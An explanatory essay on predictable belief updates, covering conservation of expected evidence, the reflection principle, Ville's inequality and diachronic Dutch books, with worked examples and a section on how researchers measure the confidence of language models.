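# Expecting to Change One's Mind: Predictable Belief Updates in People and Language Models

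## What does it mean to expect one's own belief to change?

A predictable belief update is a change of opinion that a person can foresee making. Suppose a forecaster gives a bridge under construction a 30% chance of opening this year, but is sure that in a month she will give it 50%. The two estimates are hard to defend together, though neither is odd by itself. If she trusts next month's estimate, she seems to have a reason to say 50% already. If she doesn't trust it, she needs to explain why she will come to hold it.

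Philosophers, statisticians and economists have worked on this puzzle, and in the last few years researchers have asked the same question about language models, AI systems that write text by predicting it piece by piece. Much of the work starts from two ideas. One is conservation of expected evidence, a theorem that a coherent reasoner's present probability equals the probability it expects, on average, to hold after learning more. The other is the reflection principle, the philosopher Bas van Fraassen's rule that people should defer now to the opinions they foresee holding later.

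### Credence, evidence and scores

A credence is a degree of belief in a claim, given as a number between 0 and 1. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology*, someone who is 80% confident has a credence of 0.8. Philosophers have interpreted this number in more than one way. One is as a price, so that if the forecaster has a credence of 0.3 that the bridge opens, they should be willing to pay up to $30 for a ticket worth $100 if it does. Another is as an estimate of the claim's truth value, where true counts as 1 and false as 0.

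A conditional probability is the probability of one claim on the supposition that another is true. Say a safety inspection will take place within the month. The forecaster spreads her credence over four possibilities:

| | Bridge opens this year | Bridge does not open | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passes inspection | 0.24 | 0.16 | 0.40 |
| Fails inspection | 0.06 | 0.54 | 0.60 |
| Total | 0.30 | 0.70 | 1.00 |

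Given a pass, her probability that the bridge opens is 0.24 divided by 0.40, or 0.6. Given a fail, it is 0.06 divided by 0.60, or 0.1.

Conditionalization is the rule that after learning evidence E, the new credence in a claim A is the old conditional credence in A given E. If the bridge passes, the forecaster drops the two "fail" possibilities to zero and scales up the other two by the same factor until they sum to 1. That gives 0.6 for opening and 0.4 for not opening. Scaling preserves the ratio between the two remaining possibilities, which seems right, since a pass is compatible with both and doesn't by itself favor either. *Conditionalization*, a chapter for *The Blackwell Companion to Epistemology*, bases the rule on the idea that learning should reflect past suppositions. The forecaster should give the same credences after hearing of a pass as she would have given when supposing one.

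The expected value of an uncertain quantity is the average of its possible values, each weighted by its probability. Next month the forecaster's credence will be 0.6 with probability 0.4, or 0.1 with probability 0.6. Its expected value is therefore 0.24 + 0.06 = 0.30, which is her credence today. This match follows from the theorem and does not depend on the particular numbers in the table.

Some researchers prefer to work in log-odds, the logarithm of p/(1 − p), because independent pieces of evidence add up on that scale. A credence of 0.3 has log-odds of about −0.85. In the forecaster's table, a pass is 3.5 times as likely if the bridge is going to open as if it is not, so a pass adds the logarithm of 3.5, about 1.25. That brings her log-odds to about 0.4, which corresponds to a credence of 0.6. However, her expected log-odds next month are about −1.16, well below today's −0.85, even though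 her expected credence is still 0.3. The theorem applies to the average of the probabilities, so anyone who averages log-odds instead will find a drift even in a coherent forecaster.

Last, the Brier score measures how accurate a set of forecasts was. It is the mean squared difference between the stated probabilities and the outcomes, where an outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, so lower scores are better. A 30% forecast that the bridge will open scores 0.49 if it opens and 0.09 if it does not.

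The forecaster in the opening puzzle has a credence of 0.3 today and is sure it will be 0.5 next month. Using today's credence, she expects a score of 0.21 if she publishes 30% and 0.25 if she publishes 50%. Using next month's credence, the expected scores are 0.29 and 0.25. Lower scores are better, so she should publish 30% according to her current opinion but 50% according to the opinion she knows she will soon have.

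### Three ways to expect a change of mind

"I expect to change my mind" can mean that my credence will probably move, that it will probably move in a particular direction, or that its average future value differs from its present one. People mix these meanings in conversation, but only the third conflicts with the theorem. The table shows four sets of expectations that a forecaster whose credence is now 0.30 might have about its value next month.

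| Possible credences next month | Chance of a rise | Average |
|---|---|---|
| 0.60 (probability 0.4) or 0.10 (probability 0.6) | 40% | 0.30 |
| 0.35 (probability 0.8) or 0.10 (probability 0.2) | 80% | 0.30 |
| 0.50 (certain) | 100% | 0.50 |
| 0.25 (probability 0.8) or 0.90 (probability 0.2) | 20% | 0.38 |

In the top row, the inspection, the forecaster is certain that her credence will change. Nothing is wrong with that. If she were certain that it would stay the same, she would be certain of learning nothing relevant.

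In the next row she thinks there is an 80% chance that her confidence will rise. This can be reasonable, because small likely gains can balance a large unlikely loss. Many people take it for a mistake, by analogy with a share price, which buyers would already have bid up if everyone knew it would probably rise. As Yudkowsky (2007) explains in *Conservation of Expected Evidence*, a low probability of strong evidence in one direction must balance a high probability of weak evidence in the other. A scientist who is nearly sure of a theory expects the next experiment to agree with it and raise her confidence a little, but she also accepts that a failure would lower it a lot.

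Lewis (2023), in *Rational predictions often update predictably*, argues that lopsided expectations of this kind are the usual case on forecasting platforms. One source is questions with deadlines. Suppose a forecaster gives 80% to a strike starting within ten days, and thinks it has the same chance of starting each day if it has not started yet. There is about an 85% chance that it does not start tomorrow, in which case her forecast should fall to about 76.5%. In the remaining 15% of cases the strike starts and her forecast rises to 100%, so the average of her possible forecasts tomorrow, weighted by their probabilities, is still 80%. Over a long run of days without a strike, her forecast will fall almost every day, but lowering it at the start to anticipate this would only make it less accurate.

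Lewis's other source is more general. In January 2022 the crowd forecast on Metaculus, a forecasting site, gave Emmanuel Macron about a 60% chance of re-election as French president. Someone who agreed would expect the next poll or news story to favour him more often than not, because she thought he would probably win. In Lewis's example, good news raises her forecast from 60% to 63% and bad news lowers it to 54%. Her expected change is zero if good news is twice as likely as bad. If she instead learned the election result itself, her forecast would have a 60% chance of rising by 40 points and a 40% chance of falling by 60.

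Lewis concludes from this that the current credence governs the bias in its expected updates, so a favourite's forecast tends to drift up. This seems sound as a rule of thumb for elections, but it doesn't always hold. In the strike example, the forecast started at 80% and was still likely to fall the next day. The likely direction of an update depends on the distribution of possible evidence, and the current credence is only one guide to that.

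The two lower rows of the table are the problem cases. The forecaster who is certain her credence will be 0.50 is the one from the opening puzzle. The problem in the bottom row is easier to miss, because that forecaster would truthfully say that her credence will probably go down. Yet her average future credence is 0.38, eight points above her current credence. Both cases involve a predictable update, which is a change of credence whose average over the possible outcomes, as judged beforehand, is not zero. A sequence without such changes is a martingale, a series of quantities in which the expected next value, given everything known so far, equals the present value.

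### Foresight and hindsight

The words "as judged beforehand" matter because someone looking back over years of forecasts can find a drift that no forecaster could have used at the time.

The clearest demonstration is *Learning About the Long Run* (Farmer, Nakamura and Steinsson, 2021), which studied professional forecasts of the three-month US Treasury bill rate between 1981 and 2019. The forecast errors lean in one direction, one error helps to predict the next, and forecasters' revisions predict later errors. Economists have traditionally taken such patterns as a sign of irrationality, but the usual tests assume that forecasters know the true model of the economy, including its parameters, and nobody does.

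Farmer and colleagues therefore simulated forecasters who learn from data by Bayesian conditionalization but start out unsure how long changes in interest rates last. When the simulation begins in 1951, these forecasters think there is only a small chance that rates could drift far off and stay there, which fitted American history up to that date. Their forecasts showed the same main patterns as the real ones. In a second simulation, the economists chose the true behaviour of rates themselves. The errors ran in the same direction as in the real data when the forecasters started out expecting rates to settle too quickly, and in the opposite direction when they expected rates to settle too slowly. When the starting beliefs were centred on the truth, no pattern appeared. Learning was so slow that after 70 years of data the simulated forecasters were still far from the right values.

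These forecasters therefore never expected their average opinion to move. A drift in the record is, taken alone, only weak evidence that anyone could have foreseen it. The result does not prove that real forecasters are good Bayesians, and Farmer and colleagues do not claim that it excuses them for every quantity, because people can quickly learn patterns that repeat often, like the daily and yearly cycles of the weather.

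Lewis similarly concludes that a single question can't show whether a forecaster updates too slowly. Forecasts of 60%, 63%, 69% and 72%, followed by the event, could come from someone who reacts too slowly or from someone who reacts correctly to a series of weak signs that the event will happen. Distinguishing the two requires checking calibration over many questions. Claims given 80% should come true about 80% of the time, whether the 80% was a first forecast or a late revision. If a forecaster's first forecasts are calibrated but later ones are increasingly underconfident, the forecaster is probably updating too slowly.

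The same caution applies to people who boast that opinion keeps moving their way. Lewis imagines ten questions on which the crowd says 90%, correctly, and a rival who says 99% on all of them. Nine of the events happen. Nine times out of ten the rival has watched the crowd climb towards his number, and he looks like a prophet. His Brier score is nonetheless the worse one, about 0.098 against the crowd's 0.090. (Lewis's own figures are double these, because he adds up the squared gaps for the event and for its absence.)

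An observer may notice a drift in a forecaster's predictions before she does, but it can become her problem once she learns of it. Suppose someone shows her that her forecasts for 200 earlier bridges rose by ten points, on average, in the month after she first published them. If she has no reason to think this bridge is different and still publishes a number that she expects to rise by ten points, she can foresee the change as well as the observer can.

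### What counts as a language model's belief

Attributing a credence to a language model requires a procedure that yields a number. *On the attribution of confidence to large language models* (Keeling and Street, 2024) describes the common ones. A researcher can ask the model how confident it is and take the stated figure. She can also use the model's output probabilities. A language model computes a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next, so she can enter "Fincher directed Fight Club. True or False?" and note the probability of "True". Or she can ask the same question a hundred times and count how often the model gives the same answer. When the model reasons at length, a second model, the judge, can read the text and score how strongly the text favours a claim. *Martingale Score* (He, Shirado and colleagues, 2025) used OpenAI's GPT-4o as the judge, with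 scores from 0 to 1. GPT-4o's scores correlated at about 0.75 to 0.78 with those of three other judge models, and at 0.88 and 0.72 with those of two human raters, who each rated only about 20 problems.

Researchers disagree about whether any of these numbers reflects a belief of the kind people have. Keeling and Street think it plausible that models have credences but find the evidence inconclusive, and they warn that the measurements could be wrong even if the credences exist. Jessica (2026) satirizes the argument over the word "belief" in *A decision theorist walks into a seminar*, a post on a Columbia University statistics blog. Her speaker tries "subjective distributions", then "risk representations", then "pseudo-probability representations", and the audience objects to each. The speaker also makes the serious point that the beliefs people report depend on how a researcher asks for them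 too. He et al. use "belief" loosely, for what a model expresses in its output. That is enough for studying predictable updates, because if a model states 30% and later 50%, a researcher can ask whether the rise was foreseeable without settling what, if anything, the model believes.

The choice of procedure still matters, because different procedures can give very different numbers. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (Karmakar and Chatterjee, 2026) tested five small open models on MMLU-Pro, a hard exam with ten options per question. The models answered between 16% and 29% of the questions correctly. Their stated confidence was 25 to 60 percentage points higher than their token probabilities on the same questions, and it exceeded their accuracy by even more. On easier tests, neither measure was consistently better calibrated.

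Token probabilities also change with the prompt. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, took answers that five open models had already given and changed only the text before them. The answers' average token score was 0.149 after a bare question and 0.732 after the prompt that had originally produced them, which asked for a best guess and a probability. A likely reason is that a model can begin its reply to a bare question in many ways, such as with a full sentence, so a short answer scores low even if the model has learned the fact. Consistent with this, Kim and Kang found that adding an instruction to reply with only a short guess accounted for most of the change in how token scores compared with stated probabilities.

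A researcher studying how a model changes its mind may record a jump of 40 points only because the first credence was read from token probabilities and the second from a stated figure. Using token probabilities both times does not fully solve the problem, because the reasoning that the model writes in between becomes part of the text before its final answer.

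## Can a coherent reasoner expect its probability to rise?

A coherent reasoner can think her credence will probably rise, but she can't expect it to rise on average. This follows from the definition of conditional probability and the assumption that she will conditionalize.

### The proof

Take a claim A and a piece of evidence E, and suppose the reasoner is about to learn whether E is true. Every possibility in which A is true contains either E or not-E, and none contains both, so

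P(A) = P(A and E) + P(A and not-E).

Since P(A given E) is P(A and E) divided by P(E), P(A and E) equals P(A given E)P(E), and the same goes for not-E. Putting both into the first line gives

P(A) = P(A given E)P(E) + P(A given not-E)P(not-E).

This is the law of total probability, and every term in it describes what the reasoner thinks today. If she updates by conditionalization, P(A given E) and P(A given not-E) are also the credences she will hold after learning E or not-E. The right-hand side is therefore the average of her possible future credences, weighted by how likely she now thinks each one is. This average equals P(A), her credence today, a result called conservation of expected evidence.

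Subtracting P(A) from both sides turns the equation into a balance of gains and losses:

0 = [P(A given E) − P(A)]P(E) + [P(A given not-E) − P(A)]P(not-E).

If a coherent reasoner thinks E is nine times as likely as not-E, learning not-E must move her credence nine times as far as learning E would, in the opposite direction.

The same proof works with any number of possible results, as long as they form a partition, meaning that exactly one of them will occur. The reasoner must also be sure that she will conditionalize. If she expects to panic on seeing E, she can foresee a credence other than P(A given E), and the last step of the proof fails. She also must not forget anything. A woman who saw a die land on six yesterday is certain of it now, but if she expects to forget the result by next year, she can foresee that her credence will drop to about one in six. Finally, A has to be the same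 claim throughout. "The bridge will open within twelve months" is a new claim each time someone says it, so a forecaster who reports on it every month may foresee a trend in her forecasts without being incoherent.

### One test, then another

Suppose the reasoner has a credence of 0.5 in A and is about to run a test that gives the right answer 80% of the time, whether A is true or false. She expects a positive result with probability 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.5. A is true in 0.4 of that 0.5, so a positive result would raise her credence to 0.4 / 0.5 = 0.8. By the same arithmetic, a negative result would lower it to 0.2. The two results are equally likely, so her expected credence after the test is 0.5, the same as before.

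She then runs a second, independent test of the same quality. If the first was positive, she is at 0.8 and expects another positive with probability 0.68. A positive would raise her to about 0.94, and a negative would return her to 0.5. The weighted average, 0.68 × 0.94 + 0.32 × 0.5, is again her current 0.8. If the first test was negative, she is at 0.2, and the same calculation gives an average of 0.2.

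The same argument extends to many steps. Suppose her successive credences are p₀, p₁, p₂ and so on. Once she reaches p₁, the theorem applies again, so she will then expect p₂ to equal p₁ on average. Today she expects p₁ to average p₀, so she expects p₂ to average p₀ too, and likewise for every later date. Her credences form a martingale, a property economists can test for in the records of real forecasters.

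She can't raise her expected credence by choosing when to stop testing. Suppose she plans to test until her credence passes 0.9 but has only two tests available. She has a 34% chance of passing 0.9, but her final credence still averages 0.5 across all possible outcomes.

### Expecting to get closer to the truth

Why should she run the test if her credence will not change on average? *The Principle of Predicted Improvement* (2019), a post on the forum LessWrong, traces this puzzle to the philosopher A. J. Ayer. The statistician I. J. Good answered it by showing that free information never lowers the expected value of a decision. The post answers it without mentioning decisions, saying that the reasoner should expect the test to raise the probability she gives to whichever hypothesis is true.

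In the example, suppose A is true. Then the test comes out positive 80% of the time, and her expected credence in A afterwards is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. If A is false, her expected credence in A is 0.32, which leaves 0.68 for not-A. Either way, she expects her credence in the truth to rise from 0.5 to 0.68. She can't use this to change her credence in A now, because she doesn't know which case she is in, and her expected credence in A averages 0.5 across the two.

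Mark Sellke proved the general result for the post, and it also follows quickly from conservation. Before the test, the probability she expects to have on the true hypothesis is the sum of her squared credences, since each hypothesis is true with probability equal to her credence in it. After the test, it is the average of that sum over the possible results. By conservation, each credence's average after the test equals its current value. The average of a square is never less than the square of the average, so the average sum can't be lower than the current one.

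On average, evidence raises a coherent reasoner's probability for a true hypothesis, but in the short run it may well lower it. Francetich and Kreps (2014), in *Bayesian Inference Does Not Lead You Astray... On Average*, describe Alice, who gives a 10% probability to her die being loaded. A loaded die would show a five one time in five instead of one in six. Even if the die is loaded, her next throw has an 80% chance of showing another number, which would lower her probability to about 9.64%. A five would raise it to about 11.76%. Her average probability after one throw of a loaded die is therefore 10.064%, just above her initial 10%. Francetich and Kreps asked many colleagues in economics and statistics whether they knew this result. None did, though none was surprised by it.

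Hart and Rinott (2020), in *Posterior Probabilities*, give a more exact version. They compare Alice with an onlooker, Carroll, who knows the claim is true and predicts Alice's future credence. If Alice's credence is now p, the probability Carroll gives to a move to q is q/p times the probability Alice gives it. In the 80% test, Alice starts at 0.5 and thinks she is equally likely to move to 0.8 or 0.2. Carroll multiplies these 50% chances by 0.8/0.5 and 0.2/0.5 respectively, which gives 80% and 20%.

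This ratio also limits how likely honest evidence is to mislead her badly. If the claim is true, the chance that her credence falls from p to q or below is at most q/p. For a fall from 50% to 1% or below, the chance is at most 2%. Francetich and Kreps used logarithms to derive a looser limit, which is about 15% in this case.

Whether Carroll expects Alice's credence to rise depends on exactly what he knows. In Hart and Rinott's example there are three equally likely states, and the claim is that one of the last two holds, so Alice's credence is about 0.667. She will receive a signal that is most likely in the second state, less likely in the third and least likely in the first. If Carroll knows only that the claim is true, he expects her credence to rise. But if he knows that the third state holds, he expects it to fall to about 0.657, even though the claim is true. Someone with inside information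 can therefore expect a coherent reasoner's credence to rise or to fall, depending on what that information is.

### Claims with a deadline

Questions with a deadline, like the earlier one about a strike, produce the most regular drifts. Suppose that on 1 September a volcanologist thinks there is a 30% chance of an eruption by the end of the year, and that it has the same chance of starting on each day that it has not already started, about 0.29%. A quiet day lowers her credence by a fifth of a percentage point, and an eruption raises it by 70 points. She is more than 99% sure that her credence will be lower tomorrow, but the average of her possible future credences, weighted by their probabilities, stays at 30%, as the table shows.

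| Date | Chance of an eruption before then | Credence if there has been none | Average credence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 September | 0% | 30% | 30% |
| 1 October | 8.4% | 23.6% | 30% |
| 1 November | 16.3% | 16.3% | 30% |
| 1 December | 23.4% | 8.7% | 30% |
| 1 January | 30% | 0% | 30% |

The average in each row combines the credence in the third column with the 100% she will hold if the volcano has erupted. A chart of only the years without an eruption would show her credence falling smoothly from 30% to zero, but it would omit the three years in ten when the volcano erupts.

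When a rare event would count against a claim, a coherent reasoner's probability for the claim rises gradually as long as the event doesn't happen. *Somewhat against “just update all the way”*, another LessWrong post, gives the example of someone who thinks that AI will cause a catastrophe unless somebody first works out how to make it safe. Each month without a solution raises her credence in catastrophe slightly, and a convincing solution would cut it sharply. Critics who see the steady rise and tell her to raise her credence all the way now have overlooked the chance that someone will find a solution.

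A reader of the post points out that even when a steady trend reveals a mistake, the right correction may be to move back toward the earlier credence. For example, someone might raise her credence in X each time another acquaintance says they believe it. If the acquaintances all rely on the same few findings, she has counted those findings several times, and extrapolating her trend would take her further from the right answer.

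### How far a credence can climb

A coherent reasoner can think that her credence will probably rise, but not that it will probably rise by a large factor. If her credence is now p, she should give at most a p/q chance to it ever reaching a higher value q. At a credence of 1%, for example, she should give at most a 50% chance to it ever reaching 2%, and at most a 10% chance to it ever reaching 10%.

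To see why, suppose she stops gathering evidence the first time her credence reaches q, or at the end if it never does. Her credence when she stops must average p. The cases where she reaches q contribute at least q times their probability to that average. The remaining cases contribute at least zero, because no credence is negative. So q times the probability of reaching q is at most p, and dividing by q gives the bound.

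This is a special case of a theorem that the mathematician Jean Ville published in 1939. Koolen, Pérez-Ortiz and Lardy (2025) explain in *A Generalisation of Ville’s Inequality to Monotonic Lower Bounds and Thresholds* that the theorem strengthens an older result, Markov's inequality, by covering all times at once. Markov's inequality gives the limit p/q for a single date that the reasoner picks in advance. Ville's theorem gives the same limit even if she checks every day for ten years and needs only one success.

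Koolen and colleagues show that the worst case is a single all-or-nothing attempt. A credence of 1% has the full one-in-ten chance of reaching 10% if, for example, one experiment will either raise it to exactly 10% or refute the claim. With most evidence, the chance is smaller because the credence can settle between zero and the target or jump past the target. Ramdas (2018), in *Proof of Ville’s inequality*, accounts for this overshoot by dividing the bound by the average factor by which the quantity exceeds its target. The volcanologist's credence has at most a 50% chance of reaching 60%. It can get there only by jumping to 100%, which is 1.67 times the target, so the chance is 50% divided by 1.67, or 30%, the same as the chance of an eruption.

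For a falling credence, the bound applies to the negation of the claim. Someone who is 99% sure of a claim has a 1% credence in its negation, so she should expect at most a one-in-ten chance of ever dropping to 90%. There is no matching limit on halving a small credence. A fall from 10% to 5% raises the credence in the negation only from 90% to 95%, so the probability of that fall can be as high as 0.90/0.95, or about 95%.

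All these limits use the reasoner's own present probabilities. A person who did rise from 1% to 10% may have reasoned well and seen something surprising that had a one-in-ten chance of happening. But she can't coherently hold 1% while thinking it quite likely that she will one day hold 10%. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith has pressed this point on people who dismiss the risks of AI.

### Why log-odds drift

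On the log-odds scale, a positive result on the 80% test always adds the natural logarithm of 4, about 1.39, and a negative result always subtracts the same amount. At a credence of 0.5, where the log-odds are zero, the two results are equally likely, so the expected change in log-odds is zero.

After one positive result, the reasoner's probability is 0.8. The next result will still move her log-odds up or down by 1.39, but she now gives the upward step a probability of 0.68. Because the steps are equal and the upward one is more likely, her expected log-odds rise by about 0.5. On the probability scale, a positive result adds 0.14 and a negative one subtracts 0.30. The larger size of the downward step exactly offsets its lower chance, so her expected probability stays at 0.8.

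Francetich and Kreps recount a result that also explains the drift, which Good published in 1965 and credited to Alan Turing: evidence is expected to add to the log-odds of whatever is true. In the 80% test, the log-odds of A are expected to rise by 0.83 if A is true and fall by 0.83 if A is false. A reasoner who gives A 80% thinks A is probably true, so she expects a net rise of 0.8 × 0.83 − 0.2 × 0.83, which is the same 0.5.

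A confident person's expected log-odds can also move toward zero. Suppose someone gives a claim an 80% probability and is about to see evidence that will most likely raise it to 81% but has a 1.2% chance of lowering it to 0.1%. Her expected probability stays at 80%, but her expected log-odds fall slightly, from 1.39 to 1.35, because a given change in probability changes log-odds more when the probability is near zero.

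### The witch trials

Yudkowsky's essay *Conservation of Expected Evidence* gave the theorem its name and took its main illustration from Friedrich Spee, a Jesuit priest who heard the confessions of condemned witches. In 1631 Spee anonymously published the *Cautio Criminalis*, an attack on the German witch trials. *A Skeptic Looks at Witch Hunting*, an English excerpt from the book, follows a poor woman he calls Gaia through the courts. The judges count a bad life as evidence of her guilt, and they count a good life too, because witches try to seem virtuous. If she is afraid in prison, they conclude that her conscience is accusing her, and if she is calm, that she has the boldness of a witch. If she refutes the charges, her eloquence is suspicious. Other people who hear that they have been denounced are considered guilty if they flee and also if they stay, since the devil must be holding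 them in place.

Suppose a judge thinks there is a 20% chance that Gaia is guilty, and would raise that to 40% if she trembled and to 30% if she did not. However likely he thinks she is to tremble, his expected credence is between 30% and 40%. It can't equal his current 20%, so at least one of his three numbers is wrong. If seeing her tremble would raise his credence in her guilt, seeing her stay composed must lower it.

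Yudkowsky observes that anyone who followed a single trial would hear only one half of each dilemma, which might sound reasonable. Spee had seen enough trials to know both halves. Yudkowsky argues that this is why scientists write down their predictions before an experiment. He applies the same test to the wartime claim that an absence of sabotage was evidence of a Japanese-American fifth column. Anyone who accepts that claim must also hold that an act of sabotage would have been evidence against a fifth column. He concludes that people can set out to test a theory but not to confirm it, because they cannot expect any plan for collecting evidence to raise their confidence on average.

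### Where people misapply the theorem

*Mistakes with Conservation of Expected Evidence* (2019), by Abram Demski, who studies the theory of rational agents, describes several misuses of the principle, including some of his own. One is the belief that the direction of a change in probability must be unpredictable, which the volcano example disproves.

Demski disputes the slogan that a "yes" means nothing unless the answer could have been "no", replying that it is enough if the answer could have been silence. A smoke alarm has no signal for "no fire", yet its beeping is good evidence of fire because it is usually quiet when there is no fire. The proof divides the possibilities into observing E and not observing E. People go wrong when they replace the second with "observing not-E", which leaves out the cases in which they observe neither.

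The same point explains how opposite observations can sometimes support one conclusion. A doctor may take both a very high and a very low temperature as signs of illness, because a normal one would reassure her. Spee's judges could not justify their reasoning this way, because the accused either showed fear or did not, and either fled or stayed, so there was no third outcome that could suggest innocence.

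Demski also warns against dismissing everything that a one-sided advocate says. He once did this himself, except with mathematical proofs, until he realised that the exception showed the policy was wrong, since a proof is sound even if its author would never have looked for a disproof. He now suggests estimating how good a case the advocate could be expected to make, and updating on how the actual case compares. Suppose a paid advocate can make a strong case 90% of the time when the claim is true and 60% of the time when it is false. A listener who starts at 50% should rise only to 60% on hearing a strong case, but should fall to 20% on hearing a weak one, even if every argument in it favours the claim.

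A related mistake is to conclude that someone who can't give reasons for a claim must be wrong. If good reasons would raise the listener's credence, then a failure to produce any must lower it. But the drop starts from the credence she had after hearing the claim, which may already be well above her original one. Suppose a listener gives a claim 30%, and goes to 60% when a well-informed friend asserts it. She thinks there is a 70% chance that the friend can explain why, and an explanation would raise her credence to 70%. For her expected credence to stay at 60%, a failure to explain must lower it to about 37%, which is still above the 30% she started with.

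Demski is less sure how the theorem bears on intellectual modesty, the idea that anyone with an unusual view should lower her confidence, whatever her arguments, because people with unusual views are usually wrong. He thinks the theorem applies to the details of a person's evidence, and that sorting her into a broad class of people with odd opinions discards most of those details. He is a little over 80% confident that this holds in nearly all realistic cases.

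## Why should a future opinion guide a present one?

Conservation of expected evidence covers only a reasoner who is sure that she will conditionalize. Most people who foresee a change of mind aren't sure of that, and many couldn't list the evidence that might cause it. Van Fraassen proposed a rule for them in his 1984 paper "Belief and the Will". If P is a person's credence today and P_later is her credence at some later date, the rule is

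P(A given P_later(A) = r) = r.

Under the reflection principle, if a woman supposes that tomorrow she will think rain on Saturday is 80% likely, then on that supposition she should think it 80% likely today. The statistician Michael Goldstein published essentially the same argument for an equivalent rule a year before van Fraassen, who acknowledged this in *Belief and the Problem of Ulysses and the Sirens* (1995).

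A weaker claim follows in one step. Suppose she is sure that tomorrow she will have some exact credence in A. The law of total probability, applied to the possible values of that credence instead of to pieces of evidence, gives

P(A) = the sum, over every r, of P(A given P_later(A) = r) × P(P_later(A) = r).

Reflection lets her replace the first factor with r, so

P(A) = the sum, over every r, of r × P(P_later(A) = r).

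The right-hand side is now the average credence she expects to have tomorrow.

A person's expected future credence can equal her present credence even when she violates the reflection principle. Suppose Nora's credence in rain is 0.6, and she thinks that tomorrow it is equally likely to be 0.4 or 0.8. Her expected credence is 0.6, the same as today's. But she also thinks that she overreacts to weather reports. Supposing that her credence rises to 0.8, she puts the chance of rain at 0.7, not the 0.8 that the principle requires, and supposing that it falls to 0.4, she puts the chance at 0.5, not 0.4.

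Reflection, unlike the theorem, is a norm about what people should think of their own later opinions, so Nora has made no mistake in arithmetic. The formula doesn't refer to evidence, and it is the same whether Nora's credence moves because of a weather report, a night's thought or a blow to the head. Van Fraassen wanted this generality because he doesn't believe that rational people must change their minds only by conditionalizing. He offered reflection as "a partial answer to the question: if not Conditionalization, then what?" But it is hard to explain why anyone should trust a later opinion without asking where it will come from.

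### Selling low and buying high

Van Fraassen originally argued that someone can be made to lose money if her credence now differs from the one she is sure she will have later. Suppose her credence in rain on Saturday is 0.6, and she is sure it will rise to 0.8 tomorrow. Today she thinks a ticket that pays $1 if it rains is worth 60 cents, so she is willing to sell one at that price. Tomorrow she will be willing to buy it back for 80 cents. After both trades she has no ticket and is 20 cents poorer, whatever the weather. Philosophers call this a Dutch book, a set of bets, each fair by a person's own credences, that together lose her money whatever happens. The bookmaker who trades with her doesn't need to know anything about the weather that she doesn't.

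The trick also works without gambling. Van Fraassen imagines a boy, Pierino, who thinks one block is worth three marbles but knows that in a year he will think one marble is worth three blocks. He sells three marbles for one block now and buys them back a year later for nine blocks, so he loses eight blocks. Enjoying the extra block for a year can't make up for the loss, because the story assumes he was indifferent to the first trade. And if he would see the loss coming and refuse the second trade, then he was wrong about how he would value marbles in a year.

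This pair of trades guarantees a profit only from people whose present credence lies outside the range of credences they foresee. It doesn't guarantee a profit from Nora, because her price might go down tomorrow. For that, the bookmaker also needs a conditional bet, which takes effect only if her credence tomorrow is 0.8, and a small side bet on whether it will be 0.8.

Today Nora sells a $1 ticket on rain for 70 cents, on the condition that her credence in rain reaches 0.8. She considers this price fair because her current credence in rain, supposing that condition is met, is 0.7. She also bets 5 cents at even odds that her credence will reach 0.8, which she considers fair because she thinks there is a 50% chance that it will. If it does, the bookmaker sells her a ticket on rain tomorrow for 80 cents.

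| Nora's credence tomorrow | Weather | Conditional sale | Side bet | Purchase tomorrow | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | Rain | −$0.30 | +$0.05 | +$0.20 | −$0.05 |
| 0.8 | No rain | +$0.70 | +$0.05 | −$0.80 | −$0.05 |
| 0.4 | Either | $0 | −$0.05 | $0 | −$0.05 |

The bookmaker can use the same method against anyone who violates the principle for a later credence she thinks she might have. Her loss on a $1 ticket is the gap between that later credence and her present conditional credence, multiplied by the probability that she will come to have the later one. For Nora this is 0.10 × 0.5, or 5 cents. If the present conditional credence is higher than the later credence, the bookmaker reverses all the bets.

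### Two people with one bank account

The philosopher David Christensen objected to this argument in "Clever Bookies and Coherent Beliefs" (1991). Suppose a husband has a credence of 0.6 in rain, his wife has a credence of 0.8, and they share a bank account. A bookmaker can buy a ticket that pays $1 if it rains from him for 60 cents and sell one to her for 80, leaving the account 20 cents short whether or not it rains. But neither spouse is irrational, and the husband has no duty to adopt his wife's opinion merely because he knows what it is. Christensen takes the sure loss to show only that the two opinions differ. He sees no more need for one person's opinions to agree over time than for a couple's opinions to agree. His objection also applies to the similar betting argument for conditionalization, but not to the arguments about bets placed at a single time.

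One reply is that the husband sometimes should adopt his wife's opinion. If he thinks she reasons well and knows everything he knows and more, then learning that her probability is 0.8 should move his to 0.8. Van Fraassen credits the logician Haim Gaifman with this general idea of an expert. People can often treat their later selves as experts in this sense, because their later selves will remember what they know now and will have learned more. This is a good reason to follow reflection in ordinary cases, but it depends on trusting the later opinion, and the bets don't strengthen it.

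Huttegger's *In Defense of Reflection* (2013) points to another difference, which goes back to the philosopher Ian Hacking. A bookmaker can guarantee a profit only if the agent announces today what prices she will offer tomorrow, because otherwise the bookmaker can't plan the set of bets. Both prices therefore reflect her present state of mind, and the later one expresses either a plan for changing her opinion or a firm belief about how it will change. If it is a plan, the comparison with the couple is weak, since a husband does not plan his wife's opinions. But the comparison seems fair if she only predicts her later price, because he can predict his wife's price too.

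Huttegger also argues that critics expect too much of a Dutch book. Frank Ramsey, who introduced the idea in the 1920s, used it to reveal that someone puts different prices on bets she herself considers equivalent. For Huttegger, a Dutch book reveals a problem but does not determine how to fix it. Someone who expects a drug or the Sirens' song to distort her judgment will violate reflection, and the Dutch book correctly indicates that she expects to form an opinion irrationally, but she need not adopt the distorted opinion now to avoid the loss.

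Rescorla, in *Reflecting on Diachronic Dutch Books*, finds a different gap in the argument. The bookmaker must know what Nora's credence is tomorrow to decide whether to offer the last bet. Suppose her credence rises to 0.8 but he wrongly believes that it hasn't. If it then stays dry, she keeps the 70 cents from the conditional sale and the 5 cents from the side bet, so she gains 75 cents instead of facing a certain loss. The bookmaker can't rely on what Nora tells him either, because people make mistakes about their own credences. Rescorla's example is a defense lawyer who is privately almost sure that his client is guilty but has convinced himself that he isn't sure.

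A defender could make the bets depend on Nora's posted prices, which anyone can read. This would restore the sure loss, but the argument would then be about her prices, which may not match her credences. Rescorla thinks the betting argument for conditionalization does not have this weakness. When nobody has perfect access to an agent's credences, she is still open to a sure loss if she follows some other updating rule, but not if she conditionalizes and violates reflection.

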